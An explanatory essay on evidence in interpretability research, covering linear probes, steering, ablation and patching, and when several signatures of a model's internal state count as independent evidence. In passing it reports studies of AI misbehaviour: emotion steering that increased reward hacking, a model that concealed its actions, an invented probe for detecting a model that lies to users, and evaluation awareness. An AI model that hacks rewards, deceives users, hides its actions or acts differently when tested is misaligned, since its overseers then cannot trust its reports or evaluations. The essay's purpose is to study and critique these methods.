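# Correlated evidence in interpretability: when several signatures of a behaviour measure the same variable

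## Signatures, probes and the claims that rest on them

Interpretability research studies what neural networks learn and how the numbers inside them produce their behaviour. Many of its findings concern things that nobody can observe directly. A researcher might claim that a language model internally represents whether a statement is true, or that it has an internal state that works like desperation. To support such claims, researchers collect signatures, which are measurable results offered as evidence that a model has a certain internal state, variable or mechanism. Several signatures often make a stronger case than one, but if they share a dataset, a measuring instrument or a rule for choosing what to report, they may agree whether or not the claim is true.

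Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) studied emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from Anthropic. They used stories that each depict one emotion to derive 171 patterns in the model's internal activations, one for each emotion concept. The "desperation" pattern is strong where desperation would be relevant, and adding a pattern to the running model changes its behaviour. The patterns also relate to one another roughly as human emotions do in a standard psychological map, which places emotions by how pleasant and how arousing they are. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) describes and criticises these results.

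That looks like three lines of evidence that the model has something that works like emotions. Peiris argues that all three also fit a rival account, in which the patterns track situations, such as running out of options under pressure, and look emotional only because people describe such situations in emotional words. The number of lines of evidence depends on what each measurement can show and on exactly what is being claimed.

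### Activations, probes and directions

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a long list of numbers for each token at each of its layers. Such a list is an activation: the vector of numbers that a network computes at a given layer and token position. In a transformer, the type of network behind ChatGPT and Claude, researchers mostly study the residual stream, the running activation vector that each layer reads from and adds to. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the step from one layer to the next as

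h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1}) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

Here h_ℓ is the residual stream after layer ℓ, and h′_ℓ is the stream after the layer's attention output is added. Attn is the attention module, which mainly moves information between token positions, and MLP is a small network that transforms each position separately. The formula omits layer normalisation, a rescaling step. The activation at layer 20 contains the activation at layer 19 as one of its terms, so measurements at neighbouring layers are partly measurements of the same vector.

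*How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) studies how models choose between "a" and "an". The choice depends on the first sound of the next word, not its spelling, so "an hour" and "a university" are correct. A hypothetical toy network makes this choice using an activation with only two numbers (real models have thousands). The sound number is high when the next word starts with a vowel sound, and the letter number is high when it starts with a vowel letter. The later layers use only the sound number, and the network writes "an" whenever that number is above 2.

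A probe is a simple classifier or regression that researchers train to read a variable from activations. The usual choice is linear:

score = w·h + b

The activation is h, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. In the toy case, a positive score counts as "vowel" and a negative score as "consonant". The weights also give a direction, a vector in activation space that a researcher takes to represent a variable. Averaging the activations of each class and subtracting one average from the other also gives a direction, and takes less computation. In the toy network, ordinary vowel nouns average (3, 3) and ordinary consonant nouns average (1, 1), so the mean-difference direction is (2, 2).

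Suppose someone trains a probe only on ordinary nouns, where sound and letter agree. A mixed probe, with w = (1, 1) and b = −4, and a letter probe, with w = (0, 1) and b = −2, both classify every training example correctly, so the training data can't be used to choose between them.

| Next noun | Sound number | Letter number | Network writes | Mixed probe | Letter probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
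| apple | 3 | 3 | an | +2 | +1 |
| banana | 1 | 1 | a | −2 | −1 |
| hour | 3 | 1 | an | 0 | −1 |
| university | 1 | 3 | a | 0 | +1 |

In the last two rows, "hour" and "university", the letter probe gets the sound wrong, and the mixed probe scores exactly zero, so it doesn't indicate either sound.

### What a successful probe shows

High accuracy on new examples of the same kind as the training examples shows that a linear readout can extract a signal that correlates with the variable. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a paper on models that control robots, calls this weak decodability. The readout is kept linear because a complicated and specialised enough decoder would let one say that the retina represents the identity of objects, as *Use and usability* (2026) points out in its comparison of ideas of representation across several sciences. A linear readout roughly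 approximates what the next layer of the network could extract.

Even a linear probe can succeed for the wrong reason. It may simply memorise which words carry which label, and *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes the control tasks that researchers introduced to catch this, in which words are given random labels. Or the probe may pick up a neighbour of the intended variable, as the letter probe does. Marks and Tegmark reported in 2023 finding directions that separate true from false statements, and *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) rechecks their published results against what the wording alone could predict. Probes trained on "larger than" and "smaller than" statements together reached 97% accuracy on statements about Spanish–English translation, against 49% for wording alone. But a probe trained only on "larger than" statements and tested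 on "smaller than" statements was right 7% of the time in a model with 13 billion parameters, and 55% of the time in one with 70 billion. Since 7% is far below chance, the probe in the smaller model had evidently learned something systematic other than truth, perhaps "the first number is the bigger one", which holds for true "larger than" statements and false "smaller than" statements.

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found a related confusion in early layers. At layer 7, a direction whose true/false classification flips when a sentence contains a negation explained about 0.38 of the truth-related variance, while a direction that classifies truth with or without negation explained about 0.1. By the middle layers, the second direction explained more than the first. So whether a "truth probe" tracks truth independently of negation can depend on the layer.

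A probe may also read exactly the right variable when the network does nothing with it. In the toy network, the letter number can be decoded perfectly but has no effect on the article. Something like this seems to happen in real models. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) describes a direction that reads out which answer to a yes/no question about causes the evidence supports. The direction held up against random directions, and the readout matched the evidence even where the model's "yes" or "no" answer did not. Yet the direction did not work as a switch that flips the answer. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) concludes that researchers should use probes only to generate hypotheses about causes, which they then test by other means.

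### Changing the activations

The other means are interventions: one alters the activations during a run and watches the output.

**Steering** adds a direction to the activations during a run to change the model's behaviour. Subtracting (2, 2) from the "apple" activation gives (1, 1), and the toy network writes "a". This shows that something along the direction affects the article, but not what that something is. A researcher who had labelled (2, 2) the "vowel-letter direction" would see the steering work as predicted, even though the network does not use the letter.

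A failure to steer is also hard to interpret. In *Stories in Space* (2026), adding a probe's weights at a single layer left the model's behaviour unchanged. Measurements at later layers showed that the effect appeared and then faded within a few layers. When the experimenters steered across a range of layers, the effect lasted to the output. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) cautions that the direction that best decodes a variable may not be the best one for steering.

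**Ablation** means removing a component or direction from the computation and measuring what changes. For a direction u of length 1, the usual formula is h′ = h − (h·u)u. Removing the letter direction (0, 1) from "apple" leaves (3, 0), and the network still writes "an". Removing the mixed direction leaves (0, 0), and the network writes "a", as it now does for all four nouns. The network evidently depended on something along the mixed direction. But no noun in the table produces the activation (0, 0), so the change in behaviour may partly reflect damage from unnatural conditions. When ablation changes nothing, the network may have had a second copy of the information elsewhere.

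**Patching** copies activations from one run of a model into another to see what they cause. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* gives the example of taking activations from the prompt "the capital of Italy is" and placing them in a run on "the capital of France is". If the output changes from Paris to Rome, those activations carry whatever distinguishes the two prompts. The experiment doesn't test anything the prompts have in common, such as the answer being a city. Patching has an advantage over steering because it inserts values the network actually produces, but its weakness is that a whole activation carries many variables at once.

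### Present, used and named

These measurements bear on different kinds of claim, and much confusion comes from treating one kind as another. A presence claim is that the activations contain information about a variable, and a use claim is that the model's behaviour depends on that information. Philosophers have drawn a similar distinction. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses Harding's criterion that activations represent a variable only if the system uses the information to perform its task. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) makes finer distinctions, with six levels ranging from bare statistical encoding to an account that correctly predicts the effects of interventions it had not already been used to explain.

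Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, show how strict these limits are for refusal, where a model declines a harmful request. If a probe predicts refusal from a layer, this shows that refusal is decodable there, but not that the layer computes it, since an earlier layer might encode some other concept that affects both the activations and the refusal. If an intervention changes how often the model refuses, this supports a claim about that intervention under the tested conditions, but doesn't establish that it acts on *the* refusal mechanism. Barez and colleagues similarly point out that, although a known direction steers refusal, other structures in the model may also represent it.

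A state claim goes further and gives the thing a psychological or functional name, for example by saying that the model is desperate, deceptive or aware of itself. *The Psychology of an AI Hacker* (2026) defines a "functional-emotion vector" as a direction estimated by contrasting text that conveys an emotion with other text, and calls it functional if adding it changes behaviour. It warns that the label only identifies the concept used to extract the direction. Taken strictly, a "functional emotion" is therefore a presence claim and a use claim with a name attached. Most readers care mainly about the name, but the two tests in the definition do not check whether it is accurate.

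Papers on states such as desperation report several signatures because no single measurement defines the state, and nobody has a model with a known amount of desperation against which to calibrate a probe. Researchers instead rely on expectations about what a state of that name should do, each of which suggests a test. For example, functional theories of emotion hold that emotions direct attention, settle conflicts between goals and prepare for action, while the map of emotions by pleasantness and activation predicts a geometry. This approach is sensible and has a long history in psychology, but it works only if the tests could have produced different results from one another.

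*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) shows how easily a replication can share an ingredient with the original study. It finds the emotion geometry in Gemma, a different model, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 again wrote the stories that Gemma read. The paper notes that its geometric claims concern emotion as Claude portrays it in fiction. Finding the geometry in a second model makes the result less likely to be a quirk of the first, but it does much less to rule out that the geometry comes from the stories.

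### Counting the lines of evidence

In the toy network, all three signatures are positive for the false claim that the network chooses the article by the first letter. The mean-difference direction separates "apple" from "banana", it is strong on a new vowel noun such as "orange", and subtracting it turns "an" into "a".

The result on "orange" was close to certain once the direction had separated similar nouns, so it added almost nothing. Steering was a real test, because it would have failed if the direction had been (0, 1). But it tested whether the network uses something along the direction, which is true on both the sound account and the letter account. *Representation Without Control* (2026) rightly calls readout plus steering a stricter test than either alone, but the extra strictness applies to the claim about use. Testing "hour" would have given more evidence against the letter account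 than testing any number of further ordinary nouns.

The emotion study has the same structure, if Peiris is right. Peiris says that the extraction method guarantees the recovery of any direction that correlates with human emotional scenarios, and that this is why the results fit both accounts. "Guarantees" is too strong for the steering result, because many decodable directions don't affect behaviour. The steering result therefore supports the claim that the model uses something along these directions, but it does little to show that they represent desperation rather than a situation with narrowing options.

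Other evidence could separate the two accounts. Steering towards "desperation" made the model more likely to hack its reward (pass a test by exploiting a flaw instead of doing the task), yet its text showed no sign of desperation. Steering away from "calm" also increased reward hacking, but its text was visibly agitated. Peiris thinks the mismatch favours the situational account. This is suggestive at most, because a functional state need not show in the wording and Peiris's note reports no new experiments. Peiris proposes some, such as running the emotion probes on episodes where a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, concealed what it was doing.

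Two signatures that share a direction can still provide useful evidence. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) discusses a network that learned to predict moves in the board game Othello from lists of earlier moves. Li and colleagues trained probes to decode the state of the board from the network's activations. They then edited an activation until the probe's output showed a board that differed in one chosen square, and the predicted moves shifted towards those that would be legal on the altered board. The readout and the edit relied on the same probe, so the two results have a common origin. But the rules of Othello determine which moves are legal, independently of the probe, so the edit tested a specific prediction that could easily have failed.

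Another signature adds support to a claim to the extent that its result would probably have been different if the claim were false, even given the signatures already found (the formal version of this idea is conditional independence). Counting positive results does not show how far this is true, which leaves open how one would find out.

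## What it means for two pieces of evidence to be independent

Researchers who collect several signatures for one claim usually rely on an argument from coincidence. In the standard historical example, the physicist Jean Perrin compared very different ways of measuring Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a fixed amount of a substance. The measurements agreed, and the philosopher Wesley Salmon later argued that this would be a miracle if matter did not consist of atoms and molecules. In *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, Stegenga and Menon (2017) work out when such arguments succeed and conclude that the conditions are stricter than most philosophers had assumed.

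### The convergence argument

For signatures of something inside a network, the argument goes like this:

1. Each signature is likelier to appear if the claim is true than if it is false.
2. The signatures fail separately: if the claim is false, a false positive in one does not make a false positive in another any likelier.
3. So if the claim is false, the signatures would hardly ever all appear together.
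4. They did all appear together, so the claim is probably true.

A researcher can check premise 1 for one signature at a time, for example by running a probe on a network that lacks the variable. Premise 2 is about how the signatures behave together when the claim is false, so tests of single signatures cannot establish it. Step 4 also assumes that the signatures would appear together reasonably often if the claim were true, and that the claim was not very unlikely to begin with.

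Probability theory makes these steps exact. The likelihood ratio of a result is how much more probable the result is if the claim is true than if it is false:

likelihood ratio = P(result | claim true) / P(result | claim false)

The vertical bar means "given". Updating on a result means converting the prior probability (the probability before seeing the result) to odds, multiplying by the likelihood ratio, and converting back to a probability. A prior of 0.2 corresponds to odds of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. A result with a likelihood ratio of 4 raises the odds to 1, which is a probability of 0.5.

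Premise 2 belongs to a condition called conditional independence. Two results A and B are conditionally independent if, once the truth of the claim is fixed, learning one does not change the probability of the other:

P(A and B | claim true) = P(A | claim true) × P(B | claim true)

P(A and B | claim false) = P(A | claim false) × P(B | claim false)

When both equations hold, the likelihood ratios of the two results multiply.

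Signatures of a true claim should correlate overall, so independence in this sense doesn't mean a lack of correlation, though people easily confuse the two. Stegenga and Menon use a medical example. Bacteria in the blood cause both internal bleeding and inflammation of the lymph system, so a doctor who sees bleeding should expect inflammation too. Once the doctor knows about the infection, the bleeding no longer helps to predict the inflammation. Similarly, agreement between two probes across many networks doesn't show that one of them is redundant, because both may be responding to the same real variable. The test is whether they would still agree if the claim were false.

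### A worked example

Suppose a claim has a prior probability of 0.2, and we observe three signatures, each of which appears with probability 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.2 if it is false.

If the signatures are conditionally independent, the chance of seeing all three is 0.8³ = 0.512 if the claim is true and 0.2³ = 0.008 if it is false. The likelihood ratio is 64, so the odds become 0.25 × 64 = 16 and the probability is 16/17, or 0.94.

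If the signatures are exact copies, such as one probe score reported under three names, all three appear whenever one does. The likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.2 = 4 and the probability is 0.50, both the same as for one signature.

Most real cases lie somewhere else. A shared artefact is one cause, other than the claimed variable, that would produce several signatures at once. Suppose that when the claim is false, an artefact is present with probability 0.1 and triggers all three signatures. Suppose too that the signatures remain independent if the claim is true. Each signature must still have a false-positive rate of 0.2, so in the other 0.9 of cases it appears by itself with probability (0.2 − 0.1)/0.9 = 0.111. The chance of all three if the claim is false is then

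0.1 + 0.9 × 0.111³ = 0.101

The likelihood ratio falls from 64 to 0.512/0.101 = 5.06, and the posterior probability is 0.56. If the artefact has probability 0.2, it accounts for every false positive, so the likelihood ratio is 0.512/0.2 = 2.56, the posterior odds are 0.64, and the posterior probability is 0.39.

| Evidence | Chance if true | Chance if false | Likelihood ratio | Probability of the claim |
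| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One signature | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 | 0.50 |
| Three, independent | 0.512 | 0.008 | 64 | 0.94 |
| Three exact copies | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 | 0.50 |
| Three, artefact with probability 0.1 | 0.512 | 0.101 | 5.06 | 0.56 |
| Three, artefact with probability 0.2 | 0.512 | 0.2 | 2.56 | 0.39 |

In the last row, three positive signatures leave the claim less probable than one does. If the claim is true, the signatures succeed separately, so all three appear only about half the time. If the claim is false and one signature appears, the other two always appear as well, so agreement among all three is mild evidence of the artefact.

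Every signature in the table has a likelihood ratio of 4, so readers cannot tell 0.94 from 0.39 if a paper reports only how well each probe performs on its own.

Dethier, in *The Unity of Robustness*, sets out the general rule for two results:

joint likelihood ratio = (S_true / S_false) × LR₁ × LR₂

LR₁ and LR₂ are the separate likelihood ratios. S_true is how many times more often the two results occur together when the claim is true than they would if they were independent, and S_false is the same quantity when the claim is false. With two signatures and the 0.1 artefact, S_true is 1 and S_false is 0.111/0.04 = 2.78. The joint likelihood ratio is 16/2.78 = 5.76, which gives a probability of 0.59, slightly higher than the 0.56 from three signatures.

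The rule also shows that correlation can strengthen the evidence, because correlation weakens it only when the signatures are correlated if the claim is false. If the three signatures always appeared together or not at all when the claim is true, but were independent when it is false, their joint likelihood ratio would be 0.8/0.008 = 100, and the probability of the claim would be 0.96.

Philosophers who study scientific models have argued about how much independence such arguments need. Harris (2021), in *The epistemic value of independent lies*, attacked a well-known defence of agreement between models because the probabilistic independence it relied on is not feasible. Lehtinen, who co-wrote that defence, accepts the criticism in *Derivational Robustness and Independence* (2024), but replies that agreement can still raise confidence step by step without independence, and that only a high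 absolute level of confidence requires it. The example mostly supports this. With the 0.1 artefact, a second signature raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.59, but further signatures open to the same artefact never bring it near 0.94. However, not every step raises the probability, since the third signature lowers it.

### Does varied evidence confirm more?

Scientists generally assume that, other things being equal, varied evidence supports a hypothesis more than repetitive evidence does. Philosophers call this the variety-of-evidence thesis. Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, challenged it with a simple model in which an instrument reports whether a testable consequence of a hypothesis holds. The experimenter doesn't know whether the instrument is perfectly accurate or a randomiser, which gives a positive report with a fixed probability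 whatever the facts are.

In one of their examples, the hypothesis has a prior of 0.5. The consequence holds with probability 0.9 if the hypothesis is true and 0.1 if it is false. Each instrument has a 0.2 chance of being accurate, and an inaccurate instrument reports at random, giving a positive report a fifth of the time. Two positive reports raise the probability of the hypothesis to 0.77 if they come from separate instruments and to 0.80 if they come from the same one.

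The single instrument does better because a randomiser would rarely give two positives in a row. Two positives raise the chance that it is accurate from 0.2 to about 0.76, compared with about 0.46 for each of two separate instruments. In this comparison, the effect can occur only if an instrument is initially less likely to be accurate than not.

The model suits a pair of probes when the concern is that a good result was luck. If a probe gets nine out of ten test examples right and the researcher suspects a fluke, testing it on ten fresh examples may provide more evidence than testing a second, equally doubtful probe on ten examples, because a lucky probe will probably do badly the next time. The model is much less suitable when a probe has learned the wrong variable. The toy network's letter probe, for example, is right about every ordinary noun, so testing it on more of them would not reveal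 the error.

Claveau (2013), in *The independence condition in the variety-of-evidence thesis*, argues that unreliable sources in science seldom behave like randomisers, and that systematic bias is usually the greater worry. In 2011, for example, the OPERA experiment measured neutrinos that apparently travelled faster than light. Claveau argues that scientists would have been indifferent to a second run of the same setup, because they suspected a systematic error that the second run would have repeated. Another group, ICARUS, used the same neutrino beam with a different detector, so its measurement could be free of a fault in OPERA's detector but not of a fault in the beam.

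When Claveau replaced the randomisers with sources that always give the same answer, a second positive report from the same source added nothing, and fully independent sources always did better. On Bovens and Hartmann's numbers, the hypothesis has a probability of 0.65 after one positive report. A second report from the same biased instrument leaves that probability unchanged, while one from a separate instrument raises it to 0.77. This model is more realistic for two probes that may both have learned the letter.

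Two probes usually share some of their reasons for failing but not others, as when they are trained by different methods on the same examples. Claveau extended the model to such cases and found that more independence did not always mean more support. The exceptions all involved sources with less than about a 0.18 chance of being reliable, and Claveau suggested reading them as a warning about very weak sources.

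That solution failed when Claveau and Grenier, in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, kept the biased sources but restored the testable consequences, and found exceptions to the thesis among sources that are probably reliable. One set of their numbers fits an invented case about a lie-detecting probe. A researcher assigns a probability of 0.5 to a model being disposed to deceive its users. A deceptive model would lie in a given test conversation with probability 0.33, and any other model with probability 0.01. The probe has a 0.75 chance of being accurate. If it isn't accurate, it is stuck on "lie" with probability 0.33 and on "honest" otherwise.

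A positive reading in one conversation raises the probability of the hypothesis from 0.50 to 0.79. Running the probe on the same conversation again leaves it at 0.79, but a positive reading in a different conversation lowers it to 0.67. Even a deceptive model would lie in both conversations only about one time in nine, so a stuck probe becomes the better explanation, and its probability rises from 0.39 to 0.67. The same effect explains the 0.39 in the table above. A second probe that fails for separate reasons would have given stronger support for the hypothesis here than the same probe did, although using different conversations can lower the hypothesis's probability even with separate probes.

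Claveau and Grenier conclude that the thesis is at best a rule of thumb with exceptions. By their least favourable measure, slightly more variety raised support in roughly three quarters of the parameter settings they examined. The share of real experiments could differ, since nothing suggests that all settings are equally common. *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* (2023) studies the problem with less extreme instruments, where the reliable ones make random errors and the biased ones don't err every time. Probes are similar, since even good ones misclassify some examples.

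### Different methods with the same mistake

These models start from the probability that sources fail together. Working scientists more often judge the variety of evidence by asking whether two experiments use different materials, assumptions or theories. Stegenga and Menon call this kind of difference ontic independence and argue that it does not guarantee conditional independence.

Evidence can lack even ontic independence without anyone noticing. In the 1950s and 1960s, cell biologists thought they had discovered a new structure in bacteria, the mesosome. They saw it through both electron and light microscopes, after using several techniques to fix the cells. Most scientists now think mesosomes were artefacts, and Stegenga and Menon attribute the agreement between these observations to a shared technique for preparing the samples.

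A claim can still be true when all the evidence for it depends on a shared step. In 1944, Avery, MacLeod and McCarty reported six kinds of evidence that DNA is the substance that can transform one type of bacterium into another. Critics pointed out that all six relied on the same purification method, which might have left traces of an active protein. Their criticism of the evidence was fair, but biologists later accepted the claim. Some shared assumptions are harmless because nobody seriously doubts them. For example, two probes can both depend on the rules of matrix multiplication without this weakening the evidence they provide.

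Stegenga and Menon's more surprising case involves two clues that share no questionable step. A detective has a list of suspects, half of them from La Jolla. The murderer left a blond hair and some type A blood. Among the La Jolla suspects, 60% are blond and 60% have type A blood. Among the others, both figures are 40%. Each clue alone raises the probability that the murderer is from La Jolla from 0.50 to 0.60. But only 20% of the La Jolla suspects have both features, against 40% of the others, so together the clues lower the probability to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.4) = 0.33. This happens because the two features are correlated differently in the two groups of suspects.

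Stegenga and Menon admit that the case is contrived and don't claim that such cases are common. A milder version is easy to construct with probes. Suppose one team trains a logistic regression on nouns from news articles to find a "vowel sound" direction in one model. Another team looks for the same kind of direction in a different model by averaging activations for nouns from novels. The teams share no data, code or network. Yet if neither direction tracks sound, both may well track the first letter, because most English words that start with a vowel sound also start with a vowel letter. Learning that the first probe tracks the first letter should therefore make us more suspicious of the second.

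One could object that the two probes share English spelling, so they were never ontically independent. Stegenga and Menon anticipate this kind of reply. They answer that if researchers must examine the particular claim and its causal details before they can call two methods independent, ontic independence becomes much closer to conditional independence.

Their own condition requires that each result alone supports the claim and that the results are independent both if the claim is true and if it is false. Two results that meet this condition always give more support together than either gives alone. They concede that experimenters can rarely know that the condition holds, and that the guaranteed gain may be small. Nobody can rerun a network with the claim made false, so interpretability researchers must use substitutes, such as the correlation between two probe scores among examples with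 the same label.

### Ruling out rival explanations

Schupbach argues in *Robustness, Diversity of Evidence, and Probabilistic Independence* that independence is the wrong way to describe what scientists gain from varied evidence. One of his examples is Brownian motion. The botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains jiggling in fluid and at first thought the cause was the particular grains he was using. He then saw the same movement in other pollens, other organic material and finally inorganic particles. The movement persisted when later experimenters changed the fluid, the container and the surroundings, and Perrin eventually cited this persistence as evidence for unseen motion within the fluid.

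The experiments with pollen and inorganic dust in the same water fail every test of independence that Schupbach considers. They share many possible sources of error, such as the container or the way the experimenter suspends the particles. Their results aren't conditionally independent either. If the molecular account is false, the movement might come from something in the particles, and then seeing one kind of pollen move makes it more likely that the next kind will too. Still, scientists were right to treat the inorganic particles as an important addition.

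On Schupbach's alternative, which builds on work by the philosopher Paul Horwich, a new test adds useful diversity if it can rule out a rival explanation that the earlier tests did not. Repeating the experiment with inorganic particles rules out a vital force in living matter, and repeating it with a different fluid rules out a peculiarity of water. The new experiment can be almost identical to the old one, as long as the difference between them bears on the rival explanation.

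The toy network illustrates how much this changes the choice of a second probe. Suppose a researcher gives probability 0.4 to the account that probes of this network detect sound, 0.4 to the account that they detect the first letter, and 0.2 to the account that they detect neither. Under each account, a probe passes a test with probability 0.95 if the account implies that it should pass, and with probability 0.05 otherwise. Suppose also that the test results are independent given any one of these accounts.

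A first probe passes on ordinary nouns, which raises the probability of the sound account to 0.49. If the researcher then builds a second probe with a different training method and it passes on more ordinary nouns, the probability rises only to 0.50. If the second probe is instead a near copy of the first but passes on words such as "hour" and "university", the probability rises to 0.95, because the letter account predicts that the probe will fail on those words.

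Schupbach acknowledges gaps in this approach. Horwich's proof assumes that the claim makes the evidence certain, that the rivals exclude one another and that the list of rivals is complete. Probes can violate all three. Even a good probe makes mistakes, and the mixed probe in the toy network tracks sound and letter at once. The philosopher Branden Fitelson has also objected that elimination describes an effect of varied evidence but doesn't explain what makes evidence varied. Schupbach developed the idea further in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* (2018), though Dethier thinks this account requires assumptions that are not always plausible.

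Stegenga and Menon defend conditional independence as one good account of independent evidence, but they agree with Schupbach that it falls well short of the special support many people expect from convergence. The two approaches are more compatible than this exchange suggests, because "the claim is false" usually covers several rival explanations, and a shared artefact is one of them. In the worked example with the 0.1 artefact, three signatures gave a probability of 0.56. Adding a fourth signature that the artefact also triggers lowers it to 0.51. Adding one that the artefact cannot affect, with the same rates of 0.8 and 0.2, raises it to 0.83. Schupbach's rule identifies the unaffected signature as the better test, and the likelihood ratios measure how strongly it supports the claim.

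The rule is most useful against rival explanations that someone has already thought of. A test on "hour" can rule out the explanation that the network relies on spelling, but not that it has memorised which article goes with each noun. Using methods with little in common is still a sensible precaution against explanations nobody has thought of, since an unknown artefact is then more likely to affect only one of the results.

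## How signatures come to agree by construction

When signatures share prompts, labels or a choice of layer, their results may be correlated by construction, meaning that the signatures agree wholly or partly because of how researchers defined, selected or measured them. The table lists six things that signatures can share, ordered roughly from the strongest connection to the weakest, though a badly biased judge can distort the results more than a shared set of activations.

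| What the signatures share | What would agree even if the claim were false | What breaks the tie |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A definition | Whatever follows mathematically from the first result | Measuring something that the first result leaves open |
| A selection criterion | Any property that tends to accompany the criterion | A comparison with unselected objects that are otherwise alike |
| Labels or contrast prompts | All methods that pick up another difference between the groups | Varying that difference separately from the label |
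| Activations | Estimators that recover the same difference between the groups | New data on which rival explanations predict different results |
| A layer | Measures that are strong wherever the groups lie far apart | Choosing a layer separately for each signature, or reporting all layers |
| A judge | Scores that reflect the judge's habits | Human ratings, or an outcome that needs no judge |

### One result entails another

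If a paper reports that two classes have different average activations and that a linear probe can tell them apart, it is reporting almost the same fact twice. *LEACE* (2023) defines a condition called linear guardedness, which a representation meets for a variable if no linear predictor of that variable does better than the best constant guess, under any of a broad family of error measures that includes the ones used to train ordinary probes. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) explains that this condition holds exactly when all the classes have the same average activation. Some linear predictor therefore beats a constant guess exactly when the averages differ.

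The equivalence doesn't show how good the predictor is, and it doesn't cover AUROC, a common score for probes. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A probe's AUROC can be above 0.5 even when the class averages are equal.

The results of an intervention can also follow from the definitions. Adding a multiple α of a probe's weights w to an activation h changes the probe's score at that layer from w·h + b to w·h + b + α(w·w). For positive α the score always rises, even if w is a list of random numbers. Ablating the direction of w leaves the probe with the same score, b, for every input. These changes show only that the code works. The effect on a later layer or on the model's output is a real test, because the definitions do not determine it.

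### One criterion selected everything

Interpretability researchers often search through many components or directions, keep the few that score highest on some criterion, and then measure other properties of those few. Suppose a researcher measures how strongly each of 1,000 components responds to a concept and keeps the top ten. Suppose too that this score and three other properties all partly reflect how active a component is in general, and that each property has a correlation of 0.5 with the score across all 1,000 components.

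If the measures are normally distributed, the top ten components will average about 2.7 standard deviations above the mean on the selection score and about 1.3 above it on each of the other three properties. They will therefore score well above randomly chosen components on all three, even if none of the ten has any special connection with the concept.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) mentions a related problem in neuroscience as one precedent for interpretability's difficulties. Some brain-imaging studies selected the locations whose activity correlated best with a behaviour, then reported the size of the correlation from the same data, which made it look much too large. Fresh data would fix that problem, but it wouldn't help with the ten components, because a generally active component is also active on new text. The researcher needs to compare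 them with unselected components that are just as active, or select again by an unrelated criterion and see whether the same components come up.

### The same labels

If the labelled groups differ in some way besides the intended variable, every method that uses the labels can pick up that difference. In the toy network, for example, the ordinary nouns also differed in their first letters.

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, show how convincing the result can look. They gave Qwen3-14B, an open language model with 40 layers, 250 questions from each of three existing test sets. LogiQA 2.0 represented deductive reasoning, which applies rules to reach a necessary conclusion. ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, represented inductive reasoning, which generalises from examples. αNLI represented abductive reasoning, which looks for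 the best explanation of observations. They labelled each question with the type of reasoning its test set represented.

At layer 32, a linear probe identified the label with 100% accuracy on held-out questions. The three groups also formed clusters with almost no overlap, and the clusters differed in estimated dimensionality (about 21, 29 and 34). A reader could easily count these results as three signatures of three modes of reasoning.

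However, the test sets also differ in subject, vocabulary and layout. For example, αNLI offers two possible answers to each question, while the others offer four. A probe for the source of a question also reached 100%, as it had to, because the source labels and the reasoning labels divided the questions identically. The reasoning probe stayed nearly perfect when the researchers kept only the four-answer questions, so the number of answers can't be the whole explanation. (They also report that a classifier given only the number of answers scored 33.3%. This is odd, since spotting the two-answer questions and guessing between the other two sets should give about 67%.)

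As their main control, Sahoo and colleagues predicted each activation from the question's source, its number of answers and the length of the model's response, then subtracted this prediction and trained a new probe on what was left. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, compared with 33.3% for guessing, and they conclude that format explains all of the separation.

I don't think the control can support that conclusion.

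Because the source and the reasoning label coincide, subtracting what the source predicts makes the three groups' averages almost equal. When the averages are equal, no linear probe can beat a constant guess. Subtracting (3, 3) from the vowel nouns and (1, 1) from the consonant nouns in the toy network would have the same effect, even though that network does use the sound. The paper acknowledges that the control may remove genuine signal and suggests repeating it without the source.

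The control does show that the mode of reasoning and the test set are confounded in these data. The paper's better argument for the format account is that the labels are imperfect. Some ARC questions probably mix kinds of reasoning, so a probe that tracked reasoning should sometimes have disagreed with the labels.

The paper describes the control and two further tests as independent analyses that converge. One test compared the model's written reasoning with descriptions of the three modes, and the closest description was the intended one 42.5% of the time. The paper treats this as close to the 33.3% expected by chance, but a nine-point gap over several hundred answers is too large to be luck. The other test steered the model from one mode towards another. Steering corrected 40.0% of previously wrong answers, against 31.7% for random directions, but the test used at most 15 questions, so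 the difference is about one question. These results all come from one model, with its separate thinking mode switched off, and three test sets. The confound is likely to recur wherever each label has its own dataset, but the suggestion that the model reasons in much the same way throughout needs more evidence.

A better design varies the label and the suspected confound independently. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, did this for evaluation awareness, a model's ability to distinguish tests from ordinary use. A probe trained in the usual way, to distinguish benchmark questions from chat messages, flagged 94.5% of real user queries as tests after a language model rewrote them in benchmark format. It flagged none of the test items written in conversational form. Rewriting the queries in an academic tone without changing their layout had almost no effect,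 so the probe evidently relied on layout.

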